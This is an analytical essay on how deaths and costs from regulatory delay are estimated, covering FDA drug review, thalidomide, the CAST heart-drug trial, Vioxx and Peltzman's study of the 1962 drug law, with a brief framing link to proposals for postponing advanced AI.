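# The measured costs of regulatory delay: drugs, vaccines, nuclear power and what they show about deferring advanced AI

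## What a victim of delay is and how one is counted

In the United States a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it both safe and effective. This review protects patients from bad drugs, but while it goes on, patients whom a good drug would have helped go without it. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), Sam Kazman asked how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act if a drug will start saving lives tomorrow. By "yesterday" he meant the two to three years that the FDA then generally took to review an application. The institute is a think tank that campaigns against regulation, and Kazman wanted to replace the FDA's veto with a certificate that doctors could disregard, but his question deserves an answer even from those who reject that proposal.

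A victim of delay is a person who dies or suffers harm that a useful product would have prevented if it had not been delayed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so researchers can't list the victims by name and can only estimate how many there were.

Some researchers and developers propose postponing the building or release of the most capable AI systems to learn more or prepare first. If those systems would have sped up medicine, some of the people who die in the meantime are victims of delay too, and anyone weighing such a delay needs a rough idea of how many.

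### The two errors

A regulator reviewing a new drug can make a wrongful approval, which lets through a harmful or useless product, or a wrongful delay, which holds back a good one. The statistical terms for these errors, type I and type II, cause confusion here. Most writers on the FDA use type I for wrongful approval, but the economist Walter Williams used it for wrongful delay in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018).

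Approving a harmful drug and delaying a good one both kill people, but only the first leaves victims anyone can identify. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates this with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents, and the blame falls on the company, the FDA and perhaps his doctor. If he dies of a disease that a drug still awaiting approval would have cured, his parents and doctor probably never learn that the drug existed. A harmful drug on the market also causes injuries and complaints, which tend to drive it off again, though a merely useless drug injures few people and can sell for years. When a good drug is missing from the market, no event can be traced to its absence. The company that owns the drug knows about it, but Kazman thought firms were too dependent on the FDA to complain.

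Regulators respond to this. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, remarked that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. Williams dates the remark to 1974 and Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, to 1972, but 1974 is more likely because Schmidt took office in 1973. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* reproduces an account of the same pressure at a lower level of the agency, by Henry Miller, who worked there from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin four months after receiving the application, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval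 would look bad if anything went wrong.

Miller became a prominent critic of the agency, and most people who tell such stories are critics too, but the academic literature offers some support. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on errors of commission relative to errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse.

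The FDA may be too strict about some diseases and too lax about others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on the death and disability caused by each major disease to estimate the harm of rejecting a good drug, and data on the harm done by medical treatment to estimate the harm of approving a bad one. They then calculated what risk of approving an ineffective therapy would minimise the total harm. The conventional risk is 2.5%. Their answer was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, so by their estimate the usual standard is too lax there. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued on the blog Marginal Revolution that the method still understated the harm of caution, because it takes the supply of drugs as fixed, when long, expensive trials lead companies to develop fewer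 of them.

That post also contains the earliest firmly dated use of the phrase "invisible graveyard". When the FDA fails to approve a good drug, Tabarrok wrote, "people die but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian publisher, ran the same text as *A Deadly Caution* on 27 August 2015. Kazman had called the victims invisible in 1990 but did not mention a graveyard. By the end of 2018 Williams was defining the phrase as if it were an established term. COVID-19 then spread it well beyond economists. In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), Tabarrok quoted a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein on the FDA's slowness over home tests and observed that normal people could now see the bodies. He added that "we called it the invisible graveyard" when only a few people, mostly libertarians,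 could see it. That "we" suggests the phrase had circulated in a small group for some time, so an earlier printed use may well exist.

### How a US drug reaches the market

A company first tests potential drugs in the laboratory and then in animals. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study of the whole path, puts this stage at three to six years and shows tens of thousands of potential drugs entering it. Before testing a candidate in people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results and a plan for the human trials. *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes* explains that the trials can start 30 days later unless the FDA issues a "clinical hold".

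Human testing normally has three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, according to SafeMedication's *The Long Journey* (2025). They are usually healthy, and the aim is to learn about side effects and toxicity. In phase 2, the company tests whether the drug works by giving it to some of a group of several hundred patients and comparing them with the rest. Phase 3 enrols hundreds or thousands of people, often for years, and settles details such as the best dose.

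The company then files a new drug application with all its data, from the animal studies to the phase 3 trials. At this stage, it needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell the drug. The agency can refuse to accept an incomplete application. Otherwise, its reviewers have 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to the FDA.

A new drug spends far longer in testing than in regulatory review. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for review, which is about an eighth of the 10.5-year total. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median review time fell from 26.6 months, between 1980 and the start of FDA user fees paid by companies in 1992, to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022.

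Many estimates of the cost of delay combine the time spent on testing and review. By the time a company files its application, it has strong evidence about whether the drug works, and the remaining wait is clearly due to the regulator. At the start of phase 1, nobody has that evidence. Most candidates will fail, and companies would do much of the testing even if no law required it, as Kazman conceded. Blaming the regulator for all ten years therefore assumes that everyone knew on the first day what the trials were meant to find out. For this reason, Kazman counted only the period between filing and approval.

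Counting only the FDA's review time leaves out whatever its rules add to the years before filing, as Kazman acknowledged. Review takes months and testing takes years, so this count misses most of the delay. The FDA decides how much evidence is enough, which affects how long trials run, so some of the testing time is due to the agency. Estimating how much requires knowing what trials companies would have run anyway. A study can at least report the periods separately, as *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* does for drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022.

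### The formula

Nearly every estimate of deaths from delay is some version of one multiplication:

deaths from delay = length of delay × eligible patients per year × uptake × absolute cut in the risk of death

Uptake is the share of eligible patients who receive the drug once it is available. In a hypothetical example, 400,000 people each year have a heart condition that a new drug treats. Half of them would get the drug, which lowers their risk of dying from 10% to 7.5%, a cut of 2.5 percentage points. The count is then 400,000 × 50% × 2.5% = 5,000 deaths for each year of delay, or 15,000 over three years.

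The formula uses the absolute reduction in the risk of death, which is 2.5% for the hypothetical drug. A press release would report the relative reduction, 25%, but putting that into the formula would give 50,000 deaths a year, ten times too many.

Kazman handled this correctly for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks. American hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, 9% of them died in hospital, and the drug reduced those deaths by 18%. Multiplying these figures gives about 11,000 lives saved a year, or 22,000 over the two years the FDA took to review the application. But this assumes that every patient would have received the drug. At 50% uptake, the estimate would be half as large.

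Kazman did discuss uptake for misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. Kazman took the drug to be 94% effective and calculated the deaths it would have prevented during a review of nine and a half months. This gives roughly 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which he reported as 8,000 to 15,000. He answered the objection that hardly anyone takes a new drug in its first months by arguing that the drug would still have reached its eventual level of use nine and a half months sooner.

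This is a better argument than it looks. Suppose that N patients a year are eligible, that the drug cuts their risk of death by r, and that the share taking it climbs along some curve to a plateau U. A delay of D years slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The area between the old curve and the new one is D × U, however slow the climb, so the delay costs N × r × D × U deaths in total. Slow early sales don't reduce the toll at all; they only spread it over later years. But the multiplier is U, the level of use the drug finally reaches, and Kazman had put in 100% while admitting that misoprostol might never reach everyone it could help. (If a better drug comes along on a fixed date, the loss depends instead on how widely doctors were using the old one in the last D years before that date.)

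The cut in risk is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what patients do while they wait. If a decent older treatment exists, the new drug adds less than its trial against a placebo would suggest. Sometimes the substitute is itself dangerous. The sleeping drug nitrazepam reached Britain five years before it reached the United States, and Henninger cites an estimate by the pharmacologist William Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the interval from less safe sedatives. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok relays the economist Casey Mulligan's more general point that people without a vaccine fall back on substitutes such as closing schools or cancelling medical appointments, which no one has to show are safe or effective. Substitutes can raise or lower the toll, and published tolls often get their effect wrong.

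### Deaths, life-years and money

Counting deaths treats the death of an 85-year-old with a year to live and the death of a two-year-old as the same loss. Because drugs can only postpone death, many analysts prefer to count life-years, the years of life that people gain or lose. Others convert the loss into money, usually with the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The figure doesn't measure what a person would pay to escape certain death, which for most people is everything they have.

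The choice of unit can change which delay looks worst. Here are three invented products, each a year late:

| Product | Deaths | Life-years lost | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug, 8 years of life per death prevented | 5,000 | 40,000 | $50 billion |
| Childhood vaccine, 70 years per death prevented | 1,000 | 70,000 | $10 billion |
| Migraine drug, 10 million users who would each pay $6,000 a year | 0 | 0 | $60 billion |

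Delaying the heart drug causes the largest loss in deaths, delaying the vaccine the largest in life-years, and delaying the migraine drug the largest in money. The money figures are based on $10 million per death, regardless of age. If they were based on $500,000 per life-year instead, the vaccine loss ($35 billion) would exceed the heart drug loss ($20 billion). Of the three units, only money captures the loss from delaying the migraine drug, which is an advantage because much of medicine relieves suffering without extending life.

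Published estimates variously count deaths, life-years and money, so their headline numbers often can't be compared directly. Kazman counted deaths. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, whom Tabarrok quotes on Marginal Revolution, estimated that the faster reviews that followed user fees produced a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. In an abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution, Joseph DiMasi, Christopher Milne and Tabarrok valued a more efficient FDA at about $4 trillion to patients, assuming it would bring forward an extra generation of about 25 drugs. Converting that sum into lives would require knowing the dollar value they put on a year of life.

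## Thalidomide and other drug harms that caution stopped or could have stopped

Defenders of slow drug approval usually begin with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe while the FDA was still asking the drug's American distributor for better evidence.

### Thalidomide in Europe and at the FDA

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. It seemed so harmless that people could buy it without a prescription (Warsh, 2018, *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*). It also relieved nausea, so many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age* reports that Distillers marketed it in Britain from 1958 to 1961 as entirely safe for treating the discomforts of pregnancy. In all, companies sold it in 46 countries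 (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

A woman who takes thalidomide between about the 20th and the 36th day after conception may have a child with missing or shortened limbs, or with damage to the heart, kidneys, eyes or ears. Vargesson estimates that over 10,000 children were severely affected. Warsh estimates 8,000 to 80,000 in Europe alone, a wide range because nobody could legally trace internal defects to the drug. Up to 40% of the babies with severe damage died in infancy, and the number of miscarriages is unknown.

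The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States on 12 September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined six weeks earlier, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Under the rules at the time, the company could start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

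Kelsey's *Autobiographical Reflections* describes the three reviewers' objections. The chemist, who read German, found translation errors and unsettled questions about the chemistry. The pharmacologist asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals absorbed it poorly, which might be why they survived large doses. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". Merrell sent more data, and the reviewers again found it incomplete.

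Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for some time and developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. The nerve damage also made her wonder whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because a woman might take a mild sedative for months, and FDA doctors had recently learned that fetuses and newborns can't process drugs as adults do. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It would not run a longer study, but it offered to warn on the label that the effects in pregnancy were unknown.

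Meanwhile Merrell's staff telephoned her as often as three times a week and complained to her superiors. The company had missed one Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives, and was about to miss another. On 30 November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German firm was withdrawing the drug after reports of birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

### The American victims

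Thousands of Americans had taken thalidomide by then, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs as experimental products with very little supervision. When the FDA asked who was testing it, Merrell named thirty or forty investigators. In April 1962 the agency demanded a full list and received more than 1,000 names. Merrell had told many of these doctors that the drug was about to reach the market and that they needn't bother much about keeping records. In December 1961 it sent its first warning letters only to the doctors on the shorter list, and the others did not hear until February or March 1962.

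The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts US distribution of the drug at more than 2.5 million tablets, to about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 pregnant women. In WVXU's *An Ohio company distributed a deformity-causing drug. Survivors want recognition, support* (2026), Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a history of the drug in America, puts the number of doses at 5 million.

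The FDA officially counts 17 children harmed by thalidomide. The encyclopedia attributes all of them to Merrell's tablets, but Kelsey, who was closer to the inquiry, attributed about ten to Merrell and the rest to thalidomide their mothers had obtained overseas. She didn't claim the list was complete but thought there were probably not many more. John Swann, a retired FDA historian, says in Texas Public Radio's *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (2026) that there were certainly more than 17, and Vanderbes estimates around a hundred survivors. Most of the evidence needed to settle the number doesn't exist, because doctors handed out unlabelled pills and some later told mothers they had never taken the drug. A bill before Congress would pay each survivor $150,000.

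### What the case proves about regulation

Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the thalidomide story justifies much less regulation than people have used it to support. The FDA never rejected thalidomide; it was still reviewing the drug when news of the birth defects came from Germany. The 1938 safety law had already given it the power to reject drugs. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works, and thalidomide did work. They also quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who held that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and an application of ordinary size might have contained too few cases to notice. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, reached the same conclusion in the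 1970s.

They are mostly right about the law, and Kelsey's own account supports what they say about luck. She was not thinking of missing limbs, and she admits that the news surprised her. If the reports from Germany had come a few months later, the drug might well have gone on sale in 1962 with a warning on the label.

But Hooper and Henderson go too far when they write that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect the drug. Kelsey had asked about pregnancy months before anyone told her of the birth defects, and she asked because of a side effect that European companies already listed on their labels. Hooper and Henderson also suggest that the delay came from Kelsey losing some of Merrell's papers. Their only source is a man who they say worked with her at the drug company Lederle after her long career at the FDA. Kelsey stayed at the FDA until 2005, when she was 90, and another company had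 absorbed Lederle about a decade earlier, so the story can't be right as told. It also doesn't explain why a chemist and a pharmacologist found faults of their own.

The defect was rare among all patients but not among pregnant women, so the claim that it was too rare to detect also needs qualifying. There were 10 to 17 cases among the 207 women known to have been pregnant, a rate of 5% to 8%. Some of those women must have taken the drug too late for it to affect the limbs, so the rate among the others was higher. A study of a few hundred women in early pregnancy would almost certainly have revealed the defect, though the 1962 law did not require one. Animal tests could also have helped if they had included rabbits or monkeys, which are more sensitive to thalidomide than mice. Drug testing has since come to include several species.

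Critics who look only at the efficacy requirement also miss the rules on drug testing, the part of the reform that best fitted the American cases. The 1962 law and the regulations that followed in 1963 introduced the application that companies must still file before testing a drug in people, and required them to name their investigators and report alarming side effects at once. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, under a provision that Senator Jacob Javits added late in the debate. Merrell could not lawfully have handed out thalidomide as it did under those rules.

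Hooper and Henderson point out that an agency that delays every drug will look wise whenever one goes wrong, because "consumers in other countries will act as our coal mine canaries". The United States benefited from this in 1961, but not every country can wait at once, since somebody has to take the drug first. Confusion about who had taken thalidomide also hampered the German inquiry. H. Weicker, who was investigating the deformities, wrote to American centres and found cases only in Cincinnati. He had been led to believe that Americans could already buy thalidomide, so he reasoned that it could not be the cause.

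### Heart drugs that passed review

The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, but in the mid-1980s it approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. People who have extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists reasoned that removing the beats with a drug would prevent the deaths. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of survival.

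The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths after a heart attack. The investigators gave the drugs to heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms, then randomly assigned those whose beats diminished to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in 1989, years early. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in these patients before randomization, which was the effect the FDA had approved them for.

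The number of Americans the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. The journalist Thomas Moore, in *Deadly Medicine* (1995), estimated that these drugs and others like them killed about 50,000. At the excess risk seen in CAST, 50,000 deaths would require about a million people taking the drugs for ten months each, while 100,000 people taking them for that long would mean fewer than 5,000 deaths. Nobody kept a register of who took the drugs and why, and many patients differed from those in the trial. Some had more dangerous rhythms, which the drugs may have helped, and others had healthier hearts. It is safe to say that the drugs killed thousands, but whether they killed tens of thousands depends on how many patients took them.

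Delaying approval would not have harmed the people CAST enrolled, because the drugs did them no good. A trial of about 1,500 patients before approval would have spared them. But a delay would have kept a useful drug from other patients. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts, just as they use thalidomide for leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

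### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was an arthritis painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. In a trial that Merck published in 2000, patients on a high dose had more heart attacks than those on the older painkiller naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but that could not explain a later trial in which Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

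David Graham, a drug-safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated the toll in the *Lancet* in 2005. They used the records of about 1.4 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers of this type. They matched each of 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar patients who had had neither, and compared the drugs the two groups were taking. Patients on Vioxx had about 1.6 times the risk of those on the rival drug celecoxib, and about 3.6 times at high doses. Graham's team then combined estimates of the extra risk with the background rate of heart disease and the number of American prescriptions to estimate 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

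That figure includes people who survived, though journalists often repeat it as a count of deaths. About 27% of the Kaiser cases were fatal, which would imply roughly 24,000 to 38,000 deaths.

The estimate also depends heavily on which measure of risk is used. Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the risks in the Kaiser data implied about 28,000 extra cases, while the higher risks in Merck's own trials implied 88,000 to 139,000. The *Lancet* range is essentially the higher estimate. Both estimates assume that patients would have had no extra heart risk without Vioxx, but many would have taken older painkillers, some of which also harm the heart and cause bleeding ulcers. The net toll is therefore probably lower than the gross toll, and I doubt anyone can estimate it to within a factor of two.

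### Withdrawals in Britain and the United States

Comparing countries is one way to test whether faster approval is more dangerous in general, which single disasters can't show. Britain approved many drugs earlier than the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna (1984), in *Drug Discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States, 1964 to 1983*, counted the drugs discontinued for safety reasons in each country. More were discontinued in Britain, but Britain had also introduced more, and in both countries the share was only a few per cent of the drugs introduced. In 1995, Bakke and other colleagues extended the comparison to 1993, added Spain and found similarly low rates.

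Wardell and Lasagna, who had criticised the 1962 law, were two of the 1984 paper's three authors, but this matters little because the counting is simple. The paper counts withdrawals, so a withdrawn drug counts once whether it injured ten people or ten thousand. Practolol, a British heart drug that damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, counts the same as a drug that companies withdrew after a few cases of rash. Flecainide does not count, because it stayed on the market with narrower uses. British experience also lowers the American count, since a company that has seen a drug fail in Britain will often drop its American application. The comparison is decent evidence that Britain did not approve a large number of bad drugs, but weak evidence about how many people the bad ones hurt.

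Even for thalidomide, the number of American children spared by the delay has to be estimated by multiplication, just like the number of people harmed by delay. About 4.3 million babies were born in the United States in 1960. If one pregnant woman in a hundred had taken the drug, and 5% to 8% of their children had been affected, a year of sales would have damaged roughly 2,000 to 3,500 children. The 5% to 8% comes from the incomplete American records, and the one in a hundred is a guess. If one in twenty had taken the drug, the estimate would be 10,000 or more.

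## The 1962 US drug law and Peltzman's study of it

The 1962 law began as an attempt to stop Americans wasting money on drugs that didn't work, though it was thalidomide that got it through Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in 1959. Witnesses described companies that slightly altered existing drugs, patented the new versions and promoted them to doctors with exaggerated claims. Doctors did not pay for what they prescribed and had little reason to be sceptical. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the industry sold many of its failures, and that by the time a doctor realised that one didn't work, the company had two more ready to replace it.

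In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the 1962 law had saved consumers more on useless drugs than they had lost by going without useful ones. He concluded that they had lost far more than they saved. In the working paper *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Casey Mulligan points out that the Economic Reports of the President for 1975, 1987 and 1989 cited Peltzman's study, and critics of the FDA still rely on it.

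### What the law changed

Under the previous law, passed in 1938, a company had to show only that its drug was safe. The company's application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. The FDA informally considered effectiveness when a drug was meant to save lives, since insulin would look too dangerous to sell if its benefit to diabetics were ignored. But the agency could not demand evidence that a drug worked (Seidman 1977, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*).

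The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, added a requirement that companies provide "substantial evidence" of the effects they claimed for a drug, which meant adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Companies could advertise only the effects they had proved to the FDA. Congress also removed the time limit after which a drug gained approval automatically if the FDA had not responded, and gave the agency the power to change or stop trials at any point.

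The average review took seven months before the law and 27 months by 1967. Applications also grew longer, as shown by figures Seidman reproduces from the company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962 and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, in 1968. The growth that critics often blame on the law began before the FDA had issued any rules under it, since the 12,370-page application dates from the year Congress passed the law. That application was for a contraceptive for healthy women, which the company would have had its own reasons to test thoroughly.

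### Counting the missing drugs

Peltzman first looked at the number of new chemical entities, drugs containing a single compound that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Introductions of other new products, about four-fifths of them combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94.

The number might have fallen without the law, so he built a model of what companies would otherwise have done. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, that this number grows with the size of the market they expect, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. This gives an equation:

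new drugs this year = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs introduced so far

For prescriptions and spending, the equation uses logarithms of three-year averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. Peltzman fitted the equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962, and it accounted for 80% of the variation. The estimate of k was 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. Prescriptions had a strong effect, but the effect of spending on doctors was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

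He then put the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors' fees after 1962 into the equation. It predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as before the law, but companies introduced about 16. The gap of 25 a year was more than ten times its standard error, and Peltzman attributed all of it to the law.

As a second test, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy at the time. In 1960 and 1961, American companies introduced 1.13 new chemical entities for every one in Britain. Between 1966 and 1971 the ratio was 0.52, a fall of 54%. He thought this understated the law's effect, because British companies also sold in the United States and would abandon some drugs that were not worth putting through American trials.

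Some of the missing drugs were only late. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, traced American discoveries that companies sold in Britain. Of the 57 that reached Britain in 1960–62, only six had not yet gone on sale in the United States. Of the 28 that reached Britain in 1972–74, 18 had not. A count that stops in 1970 leaves out drugs that arrived in 1973 as well as drugs that nobody ever developed.

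### What the missing drugs were worth

Peltzman valued these drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose a new drug costs $10 a prescription. Nobody would buy it at $30, but sales rise steadily as the price falls, reaching 100,000 prescriptions a year at $10. On a graph of price against quantity, demand is a straight line sloping down from $30. The surplus is the area of the triangle between that line and the $10 price, which is half of $20 × 100,000, or $1 million a year.

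Now suppose that doctors believed an exaggerated claim about the drug. Once they learned how well it really worked, they would prescribe it only 60,000 times a year, and nobody would pay more than $22 for it. The real surplus is a smaller triangle, half of $12 × 60,000, or $360,000 a year. Patients pay $10 for each of the other 40,000 prescriptions, but the drug's real worth falls from $10 for the first of these to $2 for the last, so patients lose half of $8 × 40,000, or $160,000 a year, until their doctors learn better.

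Suppose a drug just like this one is introduced after the law takes effect and sells 60,000 prescriptions from the start. If the FDA has removed a false claim, the law saves patients $160,000 a year for as long as doctors would have believed it. If the claim was true and the law has stopped doctors from hearing it, patients lose the difference between the two triangles, $640,000, every year. First-year sales look the same in both cases, so Peltzman looked at drugs introduced before the law and checked whether demand had dropped once doctors had used them for four years, as it should have if false claims had been selling them.

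Peltzman found little evidence that buyers had wasted money on ineffective new drugs before the law. He used a national audit of prescriptions that divided the market into categories such as painkillers or penicillins. New chemical entities introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and 8.3% after four, at a slightly lower price. The share of those introduced in 1964–66 fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. Peltzman estimated that before the law, buyers wasted $0.4 million a year on each year's new drugs, compared with a true consumer surplus of $43 million. After the law, he estimated the surplus from a year's new drugs at $9.9 million.

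A drug remains useful for years, so Peltzman added up the future surplus, discounted at 10% a year. He estimated that each year under the law cost consumers about $400 million if drugs stay useful forever, or $330 million if they last 15 years. Weaker competition also let companies charge slightly more for existing drugs, which he estimated cost consumers another $50 million. He estimated that the law prevented at most $100 million to $150 million of waste, and thought the true figure was less than half that. He compared the law to a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion a year that Americans spent on prescription drugs.

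The result depends heavily on the slope of the demand line, which Peltzman estimated from 58 observations. When he calculated how the quantity sold varied with the price, he got a steep line, meaning that many buyers would have paid far more than they did. When he calculated how the price varied with the quantity, he got a line about eleven times flatter. With perfect data the two would have matched. He took the midpoint, which gave his first estimate of the loss, $420 million. The same calculation with the flat line gives about $230 million, or 4% of drug spending, and with the steep line about $2.6 billion, or 50%. Peltzman thought the steep line was nearer the truth, so he considered his estimate cautious. He also warned readers to take it only as an order of magnitude, but the losses calculated from the two lines differ by more than that.

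### The check against expert opinion

Peltzman expected readers to distrust ordinary doctors, so he looked at three groups that should have been better judges of drugs.

Hospital sales at first seemed to support the law. A year after launch, new drugs from 1960–62 had 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but under 6% inside them, as if the hospitals' expert committees had recognized false claims. For drugs introduced after the law, the two shares were nearly equal, at just under 5%. But four years after launch, the hospital share of the 1960–62 drugs had doubled to 12%, close to the 14% outside hospitals, so hospitals had been slower to adopt the drugs but ended up agreeing with ordinary doctors.

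Next he checked the lists of drugs that Illinois and California would pay for under public assistance. California listed 43% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and 29% of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. The shares in Illinois were 31% and 27%, a difference too small to be conclusive. This is weak evidence, because the states wanted cheap remedies, and older drugs had had more time to become cheap and familiar.

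The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes evaluations of drugs for its members, provided the evidence most favourable to the law. It had assessed 80 of the new chemical entities from 1960–62. Peltzman classed eight of them as ineffective or unproven and another eight as no better than something cheaper. Of the 94 it had assessed from 1964–70, he put two in the first class and seven in the second. The share in either class fell from 20% to 10%, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

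Peltzman did not think this justified the law, because fewer effective drugs were also introduced each year. By the AMA's evaluations, there were 64 effective drugs from the three years before the law, about 21 a year, and 85 from the seven years after it, about 12 a year. Even if every doubtful drug had been worthless, removing them would explain only a small part of the decline in new drugs.

### What the figure measures

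The 5–10% tax is an estimate of the value buyers lost because drugs did not appear, or appeared with less information about their uses. In 1976, *Spotlight*, a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported the $300–400 million a year as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman's article measures neither.

Peltzman left safety to a longer study, and he cautioned that his method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. According to Seidman, the longer study found that the law had produced no significant safety benefits so far and had not delayed any extraordinary advance. Peltzman still suspected that people would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs. To make that judgement, he had to put money values on death and disease.

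The tax, a loss of $300–400 million in 1970, is roughly $2.5–3.4 billion in today's money. At $10 million per death prevented, that is equivalent to 250 to 340 deaths a year. Peltzman's estimate therefore doesn't support a toll in the tens of thousands, and the loss it measures is mostly lost convenience and comfort and added cost.

### Objections and replies

Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in a *Newsweek* column, and early in 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson held five days of hearings, which his staff saw as a chance to refute the findings. Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs nobody had developed as on drugs available abroad. Nelson told him that his study was then useless.

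The challenge was unfair, because people outside a company wouldn't know the name of a compound it had abandoned. Peltzman did mention two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol was an unlucky choice because it was later found to cause injuries.

A better objection was that the decline had started before the law. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 and only 27 in 1962, the year it passed. Peltzman answered that his equation accounted for nearly all of that slump. After a boom, companies already have most of the drugs they want, so they introduce fewer for a while. The equation implied that without the law, introductions would have recovered to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s.

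That answer depends on the equation, which uses 15 observations to estimate four numbers. It was fitted to two booms and the slumps that followed them, and an equation that fits past cycles well can still forecast badly. If the industry would instead have stayed at 27 new drugs a year without the law, the law would explain a loss of about 11 drugs a year rather than 25. Peltzman also used a second equation, based on differences among 42 categories of drug in 1960–62, and again found no reason for a decline after 1962. But that equation accounted for only 14% of the variation among categories.

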